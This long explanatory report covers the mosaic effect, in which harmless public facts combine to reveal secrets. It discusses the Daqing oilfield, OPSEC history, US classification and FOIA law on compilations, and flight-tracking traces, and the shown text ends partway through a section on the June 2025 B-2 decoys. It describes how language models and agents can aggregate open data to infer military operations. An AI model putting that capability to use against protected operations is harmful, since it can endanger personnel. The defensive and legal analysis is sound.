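# The Mosaic Effect: How AI Models Infer Secret Operations from Public Data, and How to Protect Against It

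## What the mosaic effect is and why language models matter to it

The mosaic effect occurs when pieces of information together reveal a sensitive fact that none of them reveals alone. A contract notice, a flight record and a soldier's holiday photograph may each be harmless, but a stranger who combines them may be able to work out where a unit is going. Military planners have worried about this for decades. For most of that time, the problem stayed small because finding and comparing the pieces took a patient specialist with a good library. Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now do much of that work cheaply.

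### The Daqing oilfield

A much-repeated example is Daqing, China's largest oilfield, in the north-eastern province of Heilongjiang. *The Discovery of Daqing Oilfield in China* dates the find to 1959 and puts production in 1963 at 3 million tons of crude, about half of the country's output. The government kept even the field's name secret until May 1964. In a common version of the story, which Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) give in *Data Inference*, Japanese intelligence analysts worked out the field's location, scale and production capacity in 1966 from only five reports in Chinese journals, and their findings helped in developing extraction equipment for Daqing.

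Wang and colleagues do not say which report revealed which fact, but the Japanese geologist Kishimoto (岸本, 1966) went through the Chinese press item by item in *ベールを脱いだ大慶油田* ("The Daqing oilfield unveiled"), written for a magazine of the Geological Survey of Japan. His account begins in 1960, when the Soviet Union, which had supplied most of China's imported oil, cut off sales and recalled about 3,900 technicians. Vehicles all over China began to carry large bags of gas as fuel. In 1962 the bags disappeared, and correspondents in Beijing almost always mentioned this in their notes. Officials would not say where the petrol was coming from, but other published items narrowed it down.

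| Published item | What it contributed |
|---|---|
| Speech by Liu Shaoqi, the head of state, in North Korea, September 1963 | China was opening a series of new oilfields as well as enlarging old ones |
| Communiqué of the National People's Congress, end of 1963 | China could now basically meet its own need for oil, so the new supply was large |
| *Beijing Review*, January 1964 | The refining capacity built in 1963 was five times that built in 1962 |
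| Article by a deputy head of the petroleum research institute, *People's China*, April 1964 | New fields far exceeded Yumen, one of the four large fields already known, in output, size and modernity |
| *Beijing Review*, May 1964 | The name Daqing, and a setting: an empty plain with violent rain and bitter winter wind |
| Photographs and reports from the Xinhua news agency, May and June 1966 | Many workers were northerners; early housing was dug into the ground against the cold; more than 10,000 people had won commendations, which suggested a workforce in the tens of thousands |

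China had still not announced the position when Kishimoto wrote. Kishimoto thought the wording and photographs amounted to an announcement, and told readers to study the photographs.

These documents support part of the famous story. A careful reader of the Chinese press could establish that a very large new field existed, how it ranked beside the old ones, and what kind of terrain it lay in. But Kishimoto prints no coordinates and no production figure. A member of the Japan Petroleum Development Corporation's London office, writing privately in *The Petroleum Industry in China* (1974), still found the industry "very difficult indeed" to analyse and conceded that any article on it was partly speculation. That is hard to reconcile with Japan having known the output since 1966, unless its intelligence services kept the figure secret. Wang and colleagues cite only one source for their version,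 a two-page 2018 article in a Chinese magazine about secrecy work. Chinese oil was also studied openly in Japan. In *中国の石油工業* ("China's petroleum industry"), the Japanese translator of 陳 (1972) refers readers to a book on Chinese oil resources that a researcher named Kudo published in 1966.

Kishimoto also admitted to hindsight. The speech and the communiqué came out before the name did, but they didn't seem significant at the time. Relevant details are easier to pick out once the answer is public, which is a reason for caution with every story of this kind, including those about AI.

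### Terms

A *trace* is a record that an activity leaves in public or purchasable data, such as a correspondent's note that the gas bags had gone. An *indicator* is a trace that is evidence for or against a particular intention. Only readers who knew of the Soviet embargo could recognize the correspondent's remark about traffic as an indicator of a Chinese plan for self-sufficiency.

*Open-source intelligence*, or OSINT, is intelligence produced from information that anyone may lawfully see or buy. Professionals rely on it heavily. A Chinese manual by two veteran intelligence officers, Huo Zhongwen and Wang Zongxiao, recommends "accumulating information a drop at a time" from public material, according to a news article that Information Security News reposted. The manual also cites an opinion held abroad that 80 percent or more of intelligence is available from public sources.

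An *aggregation attack* is deliberate: somebody gathers many individually permitted items or answers in order to obtain a protected fact. The mosaic effect itself needs no attacker, and a government can bring it about by tidying its own files. Data.gov, the US government's site for open data, opened in May 2009 with 47 data sets. Six months later, as Route Fifty's *Worried about security?* (2014) recounts, the security agencies warned its staff that someone could combine the sets and learn, for instance, how often trucks moved between agency sites. By 2014 the site held more than 90,000. Its director, Marion Royal, could nevertheless recall only one occasion on which the site had asked an agency to take another look at a data set, and judged the threat probably not huge at the moment. (Lawyers speak of a *mosaic theory*, the argument that a government may withhold a harmless item because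 it could complete a harmful picture.)

### Deduction, leak, memory and luck

A correct statement about a secret does not prove that anybody deduced it. If a Tokyo newspaper had printed Daqing's position in 1963, its reporter might have deduced it from published items, made a lucky guess, or learned it from a Chinese engineer. The last would have been a leak, which being more careful with public data would not have prevented.

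A language model may also recall an answer instead of inferring it, because it can reproduce parts of the text it was trained on. A model that places Daqing in Heilongjiang today, for example, is recalling a fact found in any encyclopaedia. One rough check is to remove the relevant items and ask again. The model should no longer reach an answer it deduced from them, but it will still give one it memorised.

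The distinction matters because each case needs a different remedy. An owner can weaken a deduction by changing the traces. Leaks call for controlling access, and memorised secrets call for controlling training data. A lucky guess needs no remedy, and an official who reacts to one with visible alarm may confirm it. Guesses are also more common than they look. Al Ameen (2026), in *Reading Is Not Leaking*, put 128 questions about sixteen invented firms to six systems, four of them language models, and found that choosing the most common answer would account for most of every system's score.

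### Purple Dragon and operations security

The systematic defence against the mosaic effect came out of the Vietnam War. In 1965 the United States began regular air strikes on North Vietnam (Rolling Thunder) and B-52 raids on enemy positions in the South (Arc Light). By the summer of 1966 the results were disappointing. *PURPLE DRAGON* (1993), a declassified history from the US National Security Agency, reports that ground sweeps of bombed areas found lighter enemy losses than expected, while men and material kept moving south. The United States lost 228 aircraft on missions against the North between January and September 1966, according to a passage of the history quoted by the blog Station HYPO.

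Commanders thought the enemy was probably not breaking the most secure American ciphers and could hardly have enough spies to know of every operation beforehand. They concluded that American forces must be giving themselves away. The Joint Chiefs of Staff authorised a study, Purple Dragon, to test the idea. Its teams interviewed everyone connected with the raids, then watched the raids, trying throughout to see them as the enemy would.

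They found that poor security in planning and execution had been giving the enemy advance warning, according to the Vietnam War Commemoration's *Purple Dragon Study*. *Hacker History of OPSEC*, from the personal blog flyingpenguin and so a weaker source, summarizes the habits at fault. Refuelling tankers took off hours ahead and circled in predictable orbits, strikes kept to stereotyped schedules, and radio warnings meant to keep friendly aircraft clear of a target also revealed its location to anyone listening. The North Vietnamese did intercept radio traffic. On Christmas Day 1969, according to Station HYPO, American infantry near Saigon captured twelve members of a North Vietnamese interception unit, along with some 2,000 documents.

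The team named its method *operations security*, or OPSEC. It means finding and reducing the indicators that would let an adversary work out one's plans. President Reagan later required it of every government department or agency with a national security mission. *The National OPSEC Program* (Interagency OPSEC Support Staff, 1990) explains the five steps of OPSEC, which a bombing raid can illustrate.

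1. **Identify critical information.** The owner picks out the few facts whose loss would ruin the operation. For a raid these are the target and the hour. Different adversaries want different facts: a terrorist may care where a dignitary is travelling, a foreign service what the dignitary is working on.
2. **Analyse threats.** Who are the adversaries, and what can they collect, process and use at this particular time and place?
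3. **Analyse vulnerabilities.** Planners go through the whole operation in order of time, as an outsider would see it, and mark every action or record that helps to give away the critical facts. The tankers belong here. So do budgets, maintenance and administration, since the easiest indicators to reach usually lie in support work.
4. **Assess risk.** Planners match the vulnerabilities with the adversary's abilities, then weigh the probable harm against the cost of preventing it.
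5. **Apply countermeasures.** These may be changes of procedure, tighter security or deception. Where nothing affordable works, the person in charge must accept a less effective operation or cancel it.

In practice the steps overlap, and they repeat for as long as the activity lasts. The method is still in use. A presidential memorandum, NSPM-28, requires all executive departments and agencies to have OPSEC capabilities, according to *Operations Security*, a page from the US Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI). The Department of the Navy's *DON OPSEC* (2026) still teaches the process in five steps.

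### What language models change

Language models matter mainly to the analysis of threats, because they change what an adversary can collect and process. In 1990, the Interagency OPSEC Support Staff observed that distance and time had once naturally protected many indicators. For example, a public ledger in a provincial office went unread. Wang and colleagues describe three similar barriers: records come in incompatible formats, only an expert can see how some of them relate, and the number of possible combinations grows very quickly. They argue that AI lowers all three. These are the right barriers to examine, but much of the evidence comes from specialised systems for power grids, traffic and social networks, so applying it to chatbots and military secrets takes some extrapolation.

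The most obvious change is that reading everything now takes less effort. Al Ameen points out that many people write an organisation's public record, for many purposes, and that no one reads all of it. A language model can read a modest record all at once. Data.gov shows the scale involved. Its original 47 data sets form 1,081 pairs, which a diligent office could check by hand, but 90,000 data sets form about four billion pairs.

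The need for translation used to be a barrier too. Kishimoto's article was published in a Japanese geological magazine in 1966, but Wang and colleagues do not cite it in their English account of the Daqing story, which draws on a Chinese source. A language model can read Japanese, Chinese and English sources to answer a single request.

Inference can also involve joining different kinds of records. A speech, a photograph and a figure for refinery capacity share no name or number that a database program could use to match them. Kishimoto used knowledge of oil to match them. Models that accept text, images and tables together can attempt the same. Wang and colleagues sketch how one might connect a written description of an oilfield with the drilling equipment visible in a satellite image, but they don't report testing this.

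Many indicators are changes, so finding them takes repeated checks. A visitor who looked at a Beijing street only once in 1962 would have learned nothing, because the clue was that the bags that had been there before were gone. An *agent*, a language model that runs searches and other tools in a loop towards a goal, can repeat the same dull check every morning and compare the results. The owner of a secret can also use an agent to check its own record and find the gap before others do.

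Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2021) warned in *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* that future models might triangulate data to infer and reveal secrets such as a military strategy. Al Ameen reports that models can now infer personal attributes from people's posts cheaply and at scale, and that competitors, short sellers and state actors apply the same capability to organisations. Reliability has improved less than cost. In Al Ameen's tests, the answers that four language models backed with quotations were right in only 49 to 73 percent of the cases that the scoring could settle.

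### Who has to decide

Five parties can act against the mosaic effect, but each sees only part of the problem. The owner of the operation, such as a military command or a company planning a merger, knows the secret and can change its own habits, but many of the traces are in other people's files. The publisher of data controls some of those files but usually doesn't know which secret they could help reveal. The model developer can make the model refuse some requests and can monitor what users ask, but it doesn't know why they ask. If it has released an open-weight model, which anybody can download and run unsupervised, it doesn't see the questions either. The user chooses what to ask and what to do with the answer. A reporter checking whether a government lied about an air raid may ask the same question as a foreign power planning to shoot the aircraft down. The legislator can place duties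 on the other four, but has to write them without knowing which combination of individually harmless facts will matter next.

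## Deciding whether a combination of public facts is legally protected

American law has no single rule for secrets assembled from harmless facts. An official or lawyer has to ask whether the government may classify the combination, then whether a court will let an agency withhold it, and finally whether an outsider who works it out has broken any law. The answers can differ for the same secret. For example, an agency may be entitled to classify a briefing as Secret while an outsider remains free to deduce and publish its contents.

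### Can the government classify the combination?

The Obama administration's *Executive Order 13526* (2009) sets the rules for classifying information as Confidential, Secret or Top Secret. Under Section 1.7(e), officials may classify a collection of individually unclassified items if the collection "reveals an additional association or relationship", a practice known as *classification by compilation*. That association or relationship must itself meet the ordinary standards for classification, and the individual items must not already reveal it.

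Information must ordinarily meet four standards to be classified. The person deciding must have formal authority to classify. The government must own or control the information, have produced it, or have had it produced. The subject must fall into one of eight categories, such as military operations or intelligence sources. And the official must be able to identify or describe the damage to national security that disclosure could reasonably be expected to cause. If there is significant doubt, the information stays unclassified.

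Suppose the Army wants to hide the deployment of a signals company. A leave calendar shows that the company's soldiers may not take holidays after 3 June. A medical order lists them for yellow fever vaccination. A freight booking reserves space for their radio vehicles on a ship sailing on 10 June. All three documents are unclassified, and none reveals a deployment by itself, since units also cancel leave for inspections and ship vehicles away for repair. But a staff officer who puts all three in one briefing connects a named unit with a date and a part of the world. The Army may classify the briefing because this connection is new, it concerns a military operation, and an official could describe how disclosing it could do damage by letting an enemy prepare for the company's arrival.

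Small changes to the facts change the answer.

| Change to the example | Result |
|---|---|
| The freight booking states the destination and the purpose | The booking reveals the secret by itself, so an official should classify the booking |
| The briefing contains ten years of old leave calendars and nothing else | The file is larger, but nobody can point to a new relationship, so it stays unclassified |
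| A newspaper reaches the same conclusion from a port's sailing list and soldiers' public posts | The government neither owns nor controls the article, so it cannot classify it |
| The only reason for secrecy is that the deployment would embarrass a minister | The order forbids classification for that purpose |

Officials have confused large collections with revealing ones. In July 2008 the Chief of Naval Operations told Navy classifiers to consider compilation "due to the large volume of data" on the service's networks and websites, according to the Federation of American Scientists, a research group that follows government secrecy. The Federation warned that the policy is open to misuse because it requires even more subjective judgement than ordinary classification. The Department of Defense's *Original Classification Authority and Writing a Security Classification Guide* (2025) is stricter,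 telling classifiers not to rely on the amount of information unless they can explain the damage its disclosure would cause. They must also record each compilation decision in the programme's classification guide, so that a junior officer preparing a briefing knows which combinations to avoid.

The order was still in force in August 2026. Michael Thomas, director of the Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO), which supervises classification across the government, confirmed in ISOO's *Reforming the “Court of Last Resort” for Declassification Decisions* (2026) that the order defines the rules. Reform is under discussion. The Public Interest Declassification Board, which advises the president and Congress, listed modernising the system among its plans for 2026 in its *Annual Report to Congress for Calendar Year 2025* (2026).

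People who think a classification is wrong can challenge it. Officials who hold the document use an internal procedure, and members of the public request a declassification review. Appeals from both ultimately go to an interagency panel. ISOO reports that the panel has a backlog of more than 1,200 appeals, over half of which reached it because an agency missed its deadline. The process is too slow to provide a remedy during a six-month deployment.

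### Quist's objection

Some specialists think classification by compilation rests on a mistake. Arvin Quist, a classification officer at the Oak Ridge nuclear complex in Tennessee, makes the best case for this view in *Classification of Compilations of Information* (1991). He starts from what nuclear officials called the keystone principle: nobody should be able to divide a secret into parts that are all unclassified. If someone cuts a classified photograph into puzzle pieces, at least one piece has to stay classified, or an adversary can put the picture back together.

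If the three Army documents together reveal a secret, the Army was wrong to leave them all unclassified and should classify one of them, such as the freight booking. If they were rightly unclassified, an adversary can obtain and combine them, so classifying the briefing does not protect the information. Quist thinks classifying such briefings does harm, because it costs money and teaches staff to take classification less seriously. In 1956, a Defense Department committee led by Charles Coolidge and otherwise made up of four retired senior officers had already cited the practice as an example of attempting the impossible.

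Quist also argues that if releasing a Confidential item does a damage of 1 and releasing an unclassified item does a damage of 0, then the damage from releasing any number of unclassified items is still 0. This is the weakest part of the case, because it assumes that damages simply add. In the example, releasing the calendar, the medical order or the booking alone does no damage, but releasing all three together does, because the harm comes from the connection between them. Quist accepts elsewhere that officials may classify an association between two facts, and would allow classification where the compiler has added expert judgement, so part of the disagreement is about terminology.

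The remaining arguments for classifying a compilation but not its parts are practical. If the medical order were classified, only nurses with security clearances could read it. Unclassified documents also aren't necessarily published, and all three may sit on an internal network that a foreign service cannot easily reach. An official compilation can also reveal more than the facts it contains. Quist quotes guidance from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission under which officials may classify the fact that a list is complete, or that it represents the government's own evaluation. These arguments can justify classifying a compilation of unpublished files, but they do little to justify it for facts already on the web, where Quist's dilemma holds.

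Section 1.7(e) also sets no threshold for how much information can be combined before the compilation becomes classified. Quist cites a puzzle from another specialist, who imagined that the location of one missile silo was unclassified, the locations of all 500 were classified, and the status of a list of 23 or 499 was unclear. The section requires a compilation to reveal a new relationship, but there may be no difference an official could describe between a list of 499 silos and a list of 500.

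Quist rejected the argument that officials should classify a compilation if an adversary would need a lot of labour to reproduce it, even if the labour takes no skill. (For scientific data, the Manhattan Project's guideline for substantial effort was 15 person-years.) The argument looks even weaker now, because language models most threaten secrets protected only by the tedium of collecting them. It has had more success in privacy law. In 1989, in a case brought by the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, the Supreme Court let the FBI withhold summaries of people's criminal records, partly because it was so hard to find all the separate entries, which were public in courthouses around the country.

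Quist told classifiers to assume that every reader is highly qualified in the field and has read everything the government ever issued as unclassified on the subject. In 1991 few such readers existed. An official who follows this advice today would look for the revealing piece before publication, because withdrawing it afterward is difficult. Under section 1.7(c) of the Obama administration's order, an agency may reclassify information it has properly declassified and released only if the agency head approves in writing, document by document, and the information "may be reasonably recovered without bringing undue attention" to it. Few documents that have been copied across the web would meet the recovery condition.

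### Will a court accept the withholding?

Suppose a reporter requests the Army's briefing under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), which lets anyone request records from federal agencies. Exemption 1 covers records that are "in fact properly classified" under the executive order, according to the text in the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Exemption 1*. Marking the briefing as classified is therefore not enough, and a judge can review whether it passes the test in section 1.7(e). If the agency has never classified the record, it may do so after the request arrives, but only document by document and with the personal involvement of its head, deputy head or senior security official.

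Agencies often defend these refusals with the mosaic theory, the idea that insignificant facts become significant in combination. Jaffer (2010), in *The Mosaic Theory*, finds this uncontroversial as a description of the world, but government lawyers usually offer it as an argument for secrecy, and judges have accepted it in a widening range of cases.

Victor Marchetti left the CIA in 1969 after 14 years, the last of them near the top of the agency, and planned a book about it. The CIA went to court to enforce a secrecy agreement he had signed on joining. A federal appeals court upheld the agreement, but only for classified information that was not already public. In *United States v. Marchetti*, Haynsworth (1972) wrote that judges should not review classifications because they could not learn enough about foreign intelligence to do it well: "What may seem trivial to the uninformed, may appear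 of great moment" to someone who sees the whole scene. Judge Craven agreed with the result but rejected a flat rule that courts could never review classifications. He would have presumed that a classification was reasonable and made the challenger prove otherwise.

*Halkin v. Helms* (1978) extended the reasoning to people who had not signed secrecy agreements. Opponents of the Vietnam War sued over the suspected interception of their overseas messages, and the government invoked the state secrets privilege, which lets it keep evidence out of a lawsuit. The appeals court agreed that the government did not have to confirm whether it had intercepted anything. In a passage that Quist quotes, the judges wrote that modern intelligence work is more like building a mosaic than managing "a cloak and dagger affair".

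The Supreme Court took up the idea in *CIA v. Sims* (1985). Two people had requested the names of the universities and researchers that had worked on MKULTRA, a CIA research programme on controlling human behaviour. The Court held that the CIA could withhold both sets of names under a separate statute that made its director responsible for protecting intelligence sources. It repeated the sentence from *Marchetti* and reasoned that an observer might use an institution's seemingly innocuous name to identify the researcher who worked there.

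*Center for National Security Studies v. Department of Justice* (2003) went further by protecting records that were not classified. After the attacks of September 2001, the government detained more than a thousand people. Civil liberties groups asked who they were, and a trial judge ordered the government to release the names of the detainees and their lawyers. The appeals court reversed that order two to one, under an exemption for law enforcement records. The majority accepted that a full list would show terrorist groups the course of the investigation, including which of their members the government had missed. Judge Tatel, dissenting, thought the majority had deferred to vague and poorly explained claims.

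These opinions established the principle. A separate group of cases, which Quist reviews, concerned actual compilations, and their results are less uniform.

| Case | What the requester wanted | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| *Florence v. Department of Defense* (1976) | An index of unclassified titles of defence research reports, which the department classified because it showed research trends | The judge ordered release of the unclassified entries, which in practice meant the whole index |
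| *Halperin v. National Security Council* (1978) | A list of the council's study and decision papers, including unclassified titles | The council could withhold it; the order and dates of the titles showed what worried the president and when |
| *Taylor v. Department of the Army* (1982) | Readiness ratings for all 168 major Army combat units | The trial judge ordered release; the appeals court reversed |
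| *American Friends Service Committee v. Department of Defense* (1987) | Bulletins listing defence research reports | The appeals court accepted the theory but sent the case back to find out, among other things, whether a significant number of the entries also appeared in the National Technical Information Service's catalogue, which anyone could read at a public library |

*Taylor* is the case closest to the present problem. An Army regulation stated that a single unit's ratings were unclassified. The trial judge therefore saw no point in withholding the full set, since different people could each request one unit's ratings and combine them. The Army answered that it would have noticed such an attempt very early and stopped supplying ratings. Immediately after refusing the request, it had also rewritten its regulation to make individual ratings Confidential. This is the repair Quist recommends,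 and it tends to support the view that the original error was leaving individual ratings unclassified.

### Pozen's criticism and the government's reply

David Pozen, then a law student, wrote the fullest criticism of the theory in a 2005 *Yale Law Journal* Note. In the abstract, which the blog Resource Connection (2005) reprinted, Pozen calls the mosaic theory "essentially valid" but criticizes agencies for using it, especially after September 2001, in ways that are unfalsifiable, at odds with FOIA, and open to abuse and overbreadth.

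A mosaic claim is hard to falsify. Suppose an agency refuses to release a canteen menu, arguing that a foreign service might hold the other pieces of a puzzle. The requester cannot show that no such pieces exist, and the agency won't name them because doing so would help complete the puzzle. Arguing that the menu is harmless doesn't help, because the theory is about harmless items. The judge must decide whether to trust the agency, and one reason to do so, under the theory, is that judges see too little of the picture. The same argument could cover any record, however dull. Pozen concluded that courts should examine mosaic claims more closely than precedent required.

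The government responds first that adversaries do work this way. According to the opening of a 2019 appeals court opinion by Judge Williams, William Webster, then director of the FBI, made this case in a 1982 article that discussed seemingly innocuous information released under FOIA and described a test called Operation Mosaic. An agency may also know from its own sources what an adversary already has, but be unable to reveal this in open court. Lastly, wrongly releasing a document is harder to correct than wrongly withholding it, because a judge can order a release later but nobody can recall a released document.

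These are reasons for hearing part of the evidence in private, but they don't show that an agency should be excused from giving evidence. Congress already allowed for private review in 1974, when it changed FOIA so that judges could inspect classified records in chambers. According to the Department of Justice's guide to the exemption, the federal appeals court in Washington called for such inspection in 1978 even where nobody had shown bad faith by the agency, while still telling judges to give "substantial weight" to the agency's sworn explanation. Pozen's complaint is therefore strongest against judges who don't use this power.

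Agencies sometimes lose these cases. The researcher Ryan Shapiro asked the FBI for the records it creates when handling other people's requests. The FBI had a policy of withholding all such records from the previous 25 years if the request concerned investigative files, because it feared that readers could learn about informants and investigations by comparing its responses, including those saying it had no records. The trial judge rejected that policy as too sweeping, and by the time of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Shapiro v. Department of Justice* (2017), the FBI was defending a narrower one. Shapiro also requested records about the FBI's own use of mosaic theory. The D.C. Circuit's *Shapiro v. Department of Justice* (2019) reversed a ruling in the agency's favour because the FBI's affidavit did not explain why it had set aside files that it first listed as relevant.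 That decision concerned the FBI's account of its search, so it is only weak evidence that judges have become sceptical of the theory.

Prior publication can also defeat a refusal. *Waiver and Prior Disclosure*, from the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, explains that courts see no purpose in an exemption once the information is "truly public". But the requester generally has to find the same information in an official release, and a convincing deduction from other facts is not enough. In *Osen LLC v. United States Central Command* (2020), a federal appeals court let the military withhold images connected with particular terrorist attacks even though the Defense Department had released similar images from other attacks. The judges gave substantial weight to the military's view of the risk. A reporter who uses a chatbot to correctly infer the signals company's deployment therefore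 gains no right to the Army's briefing.

Language models could make some mosaic claims easier to test. An agency could give a model the public record with and without the disputed item, run each version many times, and show the judge in private whether the item changed what the model inferred. If it didn't, a foreign service with its own secret sources might still be able to use the item, but the judge would have some evidence besides the agency's word.

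### Does an outsider who works out the secret break the law?

For most people the main legal risk is the Espionage Act of 1917, which punishes several ways of obtaining or passing on information "relating to the national defense". Congress wrote it before the modern classification system existed, and its main provisions do not require that the information be classified.

The Supreme Court read "national defence" broadly in *Gorin v. United States* (1941). Hafis Salich, a civilian investigator for naval intelligence in California, had sold the contents of more than fifty reports, mostly about Japanese activities, to Mihail Gorin, a Soviet citizen. The Court upheld both men's convictions and held that the phrase covers military establishments and all the "related activities of national preparedness". It reasoned that the statute was not too vague because the defendant must intend the information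 to injure the United States or help a foreign nation, or have reason to believe that it will. The Court added that this intent would be unlikely where the armed forces had published the information themselves.

*United States v. Heine* (1945) turned that remark into a defence for people who compile public information. Edmund Heine, a naturalised American who had worked for car manufacturers in Germany, prepared reports on the American aircraft industry for German contacts before the United States entered the war. His material came from magazines, newspapers, technical catalogues, a world's fair, and conversations and letters with people in the industry. Although he clearly meant to help Germany, the appeals court reversed his espionage conviction. Judge Learned Hand reasoned that anyone willing to take the trouble could lawfully have found and collated the same facts, and that the armed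 forces had never asked the manufacturers to withhold them. Because the facts could lawfully be spread at home, Hand concluded, they could also be sent abroad, and the skill and labour Heine put into the reports did not make them secret.

Other judges have adopted the rule. Quist quotes jury instructions from *United States v. Dedeyan* (1978), under which information from lawful public sources does not relate to the national defence if the government has made no effort to guard it. The appeals court approved the instructions but also upheld the conviction.

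*Heine* has limits. All of Heine's sources were lawful. If he had bought one guarded drawing from a factory clerk to fill a gap in the reports, the defence would have failed for that drawing. The court also left in place his separate conviction for acting as a foreign agent without registering. Insiders are in a worse position than strangers because they have signed agreements. Haynsworth wrote that Marchetti could repeat classified information once it was public, but that rumour and speculation did not count as disclosure. Someone "in a position to know officially" could therefore still be stopped from confirming a rumour.

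### Nuclear "restricted data"

Nuclear weapons information falls under a separate law, the Atomic Energy Act of 1954. It defines *restricted data* as all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, on the production of materials such as plutonium and enriched uranium, or on the use of those materials to produce energy, unless the government has removed the data from the category. No official has to decide that a particular fact is secret, so lawyers call such information "born secret". Quist notes that the definition also lacks the explicit requirement that the government own or control the information. Read literally, it covers a weapon design idea that a private citizen gets from reading physics textbooks.

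In 1979 the US government sued to stop *The Progressive*, a magazine, from printing an article on the hydrogen bomb. Howard Morland, a freelance writer, had based the article on published material, interviews and visits to weapons plants. The government argued, among other things, that it could censor public information once somebody had combined it into something dangerous. Judge Robert Warren doubted that everything in the article was public and temporarily banned publication, reasoning that a mistake in the magazine's favour might contribute to nuclear war. While the appeal was pending, a Wisconsin newspaper printed a letter on the same subject by Charles Hansen, a computer programmer. The government then dropped the case, and the magazine ran the article.

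As a result, no appeals court decided whether the state can own a private person's deductions. Warren's order shows that one judge would temporarily stop publication in a case with extremely alarming facts. The outcome also supports Quist's remark that classifying restricted data is generally futile if the government cannot control where it goes.

### When a model draws the inference

How these rules apply to language models is largely untested. The easiest case is a user who asks a chatbot to combine published facts about an ordinary military subject and then publishes the answer. Heine combined such facts manually, and Hand's reasoning did not depend on how long the work took, so it would be odd if a chatbot's speed made the same act a crime.

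Training data complicates this because a model may have learned from a leaked document, so an answer that looks like a deduction from shipping notices may instead repeat the leak. Heine could list his sources, but a chatbot's user often cannot, and even the developer may struggle to trace where an answer came from. A court would have to decide whether the information is still "guarded" when copies of the leak are widely available online, and whether a user who knew nothing of the leak had any reason to expect harm.

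The mental element is a separate problem because a model is not a legal person, so prosecutors would have to examine the intentions and knowledge of the people around it. The user may have asked an innocent question, and the developer ordinarily does not know it was asked. The developer's position changes if an official writes to say that the model is answering questions about a particular deployment and the developer leaves it running. It is unsettled whether that letter would give the developer "reason to believe" under the Espionage Act, and whether legislators should place new duties on developers is a separate question. The doubt is greater for restricted data, because the definition covers the information wherever it came from.

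Whether a model's output can be classified also depends on who runs the model. If the Army runs one over its own unclassified files, the government has produced the result, so section 1.7(e) can apply to it. The order doesn't cover the same result if a student generates it on a laptop from public sources. It may cover a contractor's result, depending on whether the contractor produced it for the government.

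### The other mosaic theory

American lawyers also use the name "mosaic theory" for a separate doctrine about police searches under the Fourth Amendment, which restricts unreasonable searches by the government. In 2010 the federal appeals court in Washington held in *United States v. Maynard* that tracking a suspect's car by GPS for four weeks was a search, although anyone may watch a car make a single trip. The judges borrowed the idea from secrecy law; emptywheel's *Why DOJ Withheld the Correlations Opinion* reproduces the passage in which they cite *Sims*. The Supreme Court decided the same case as *United States v. Jones* (2012) on the narrower ground that police had physically attached the device, but separate opinions by Justices Alito and Sotomayor supported some version of the mosaic approach, as Just Security recounts. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018) the Court held that obtaining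 seven days of a person's phone-location records is a search, which normally requires a warrant. The doctrine protects individuals when the government combines information about them, but it gives the government no power to keep anything secret and does not bind private companies or foreign intelligence services.

### Britain and China

British law is stricter on someone in Heine's position. Section 3 of the National Security Act 2023 makes it an offence to do something intended to give material help to a foreign intelligence service in its activities in the United Kingdom, even if the help involves no secret information. Sending a foreign service a digest of trade magazines could be an offence. When someone requests documents, British authorities may argue that an item would be harmful in combination with others. But the general national security exemption in the Freedom of Information Act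 2000 is subject to a public interest test, so authorities may have to release an item despite a real mosaic risk if the case for openness is stronger. Exemption 1 of the US Freedom of Information Act has no such balancing test.

China has written the mosaic effect into law. Article 36 of its Law on Guarding State Secrets, as revised in 2024, directs the secrecy authorities to guard against leaks caused by aggregating and linking data, and requires state bodies to tighten control of data that become state secrets once combined. The Data Security Law of 2021 requires data to be graded by the harm their misuse could do, with the strictest controls on "core" data bearing on national security and the economy. Neither law contains anything like the rule in *Heine*. In 2010 a Beijing court sentenced Xue Feng, an American geologist, to eight years in prison over the purchase of a database on the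 locations and reserves of Chinese oil wells. Xue said that the database was an ordinary commercial product and that the authorities had declared it secret only after the sale.

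## What flights, ships, phones and purchases reveal, and how operations hide it

American law leaves outsiders largely free to combine public records, so a commander who wants to keep an operation secret has to address the records themselves. Four kinds matter most: the positions that aircraft broadcast, the positions that ships broadcast along with notices from ports and navies, the location data that phone apps collect, and government contract records. Each serves an ordinary purpose, such as preventing collisions or corruption, and suppressing it undermines that purpose. The patterns in these records can also have innocent explanations, so people can badly misread them.

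### Aircraft broadcasts

Most aircraft carry a transmitter that determines their position by satellite and broadcasts it about once a second, along with their altitude, speed and identity. This system, ADS-B (Automatic Dependent Surveillance–Broadcast), is unencrypted because controllers and pilots in every country need to read it. Hobbyists with cheap receivers can read it too, and many share the data with public tracking websites. Aviation authorities also publish notices warning pilots of hazards such as mid-air refuelling, and controllers talk to crews over open radio channels.

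Enthusiasts can expose an operation without any attacker directing them. In 2011 the Defense Intelligence Agency described an enthusiast whose social media posts about personnel movements and operating locations revealed details of American air operations in Libya. The case appears in *Information Environment* (2025), an audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal agencies for Congress.

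A single flight is weak evidence of a secret operation. Tankers also cross oceans to support exercises, train their own crews and help fighters move between bases, and American bombers regularly deploy to Guam.

One countermeasure is to stop broadcasting, which military crews may do on sensitive flights, but other aircraft then lose one means of seeing them. The Army helicopter that collided with an airliner near Washington in January 2025, killing 67 people, was not broadcasting ADS-B, although controllers could see it on radar.

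### The B-2 decoys of June 2025

The US Air Force used these traces to mislead observers during its attack on Iran's nuclear sites, Operation Midnight Hammer. On the night of 20 to 21 June 2025, eight B-2 stealth bombers left Whiteman Air Force Base in Missouri and turned west towards the Pacific. Amateur trackers plotted their progress on social media, according to *Pentagon Elaborate ruse made Tehran look wrong way* (Borger, 2025).

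The trackers had several consistent traces. TWZ's *B-2 Bombers Head West Across Pacific Amidst Iran Crisis* (2025), written while the bombers were in the air, mentions a published notice of refuelling near Hawaii, tanker tracks and air traffic control recordings. Whiteman's airfield had also reopened on 19 June, four days before scheduled maintenance was due to end, and transport aircraft had begun to arrive. Reuters' *US Sneak Attack Used Decoy B-2 Deployment to Misdirect Iran Forces* (2025) recounts that experts thought the bombers were moving to Guam in case President Trump ordered a strike. Two days earlier, the White House had said Trump would decide within two weeks.

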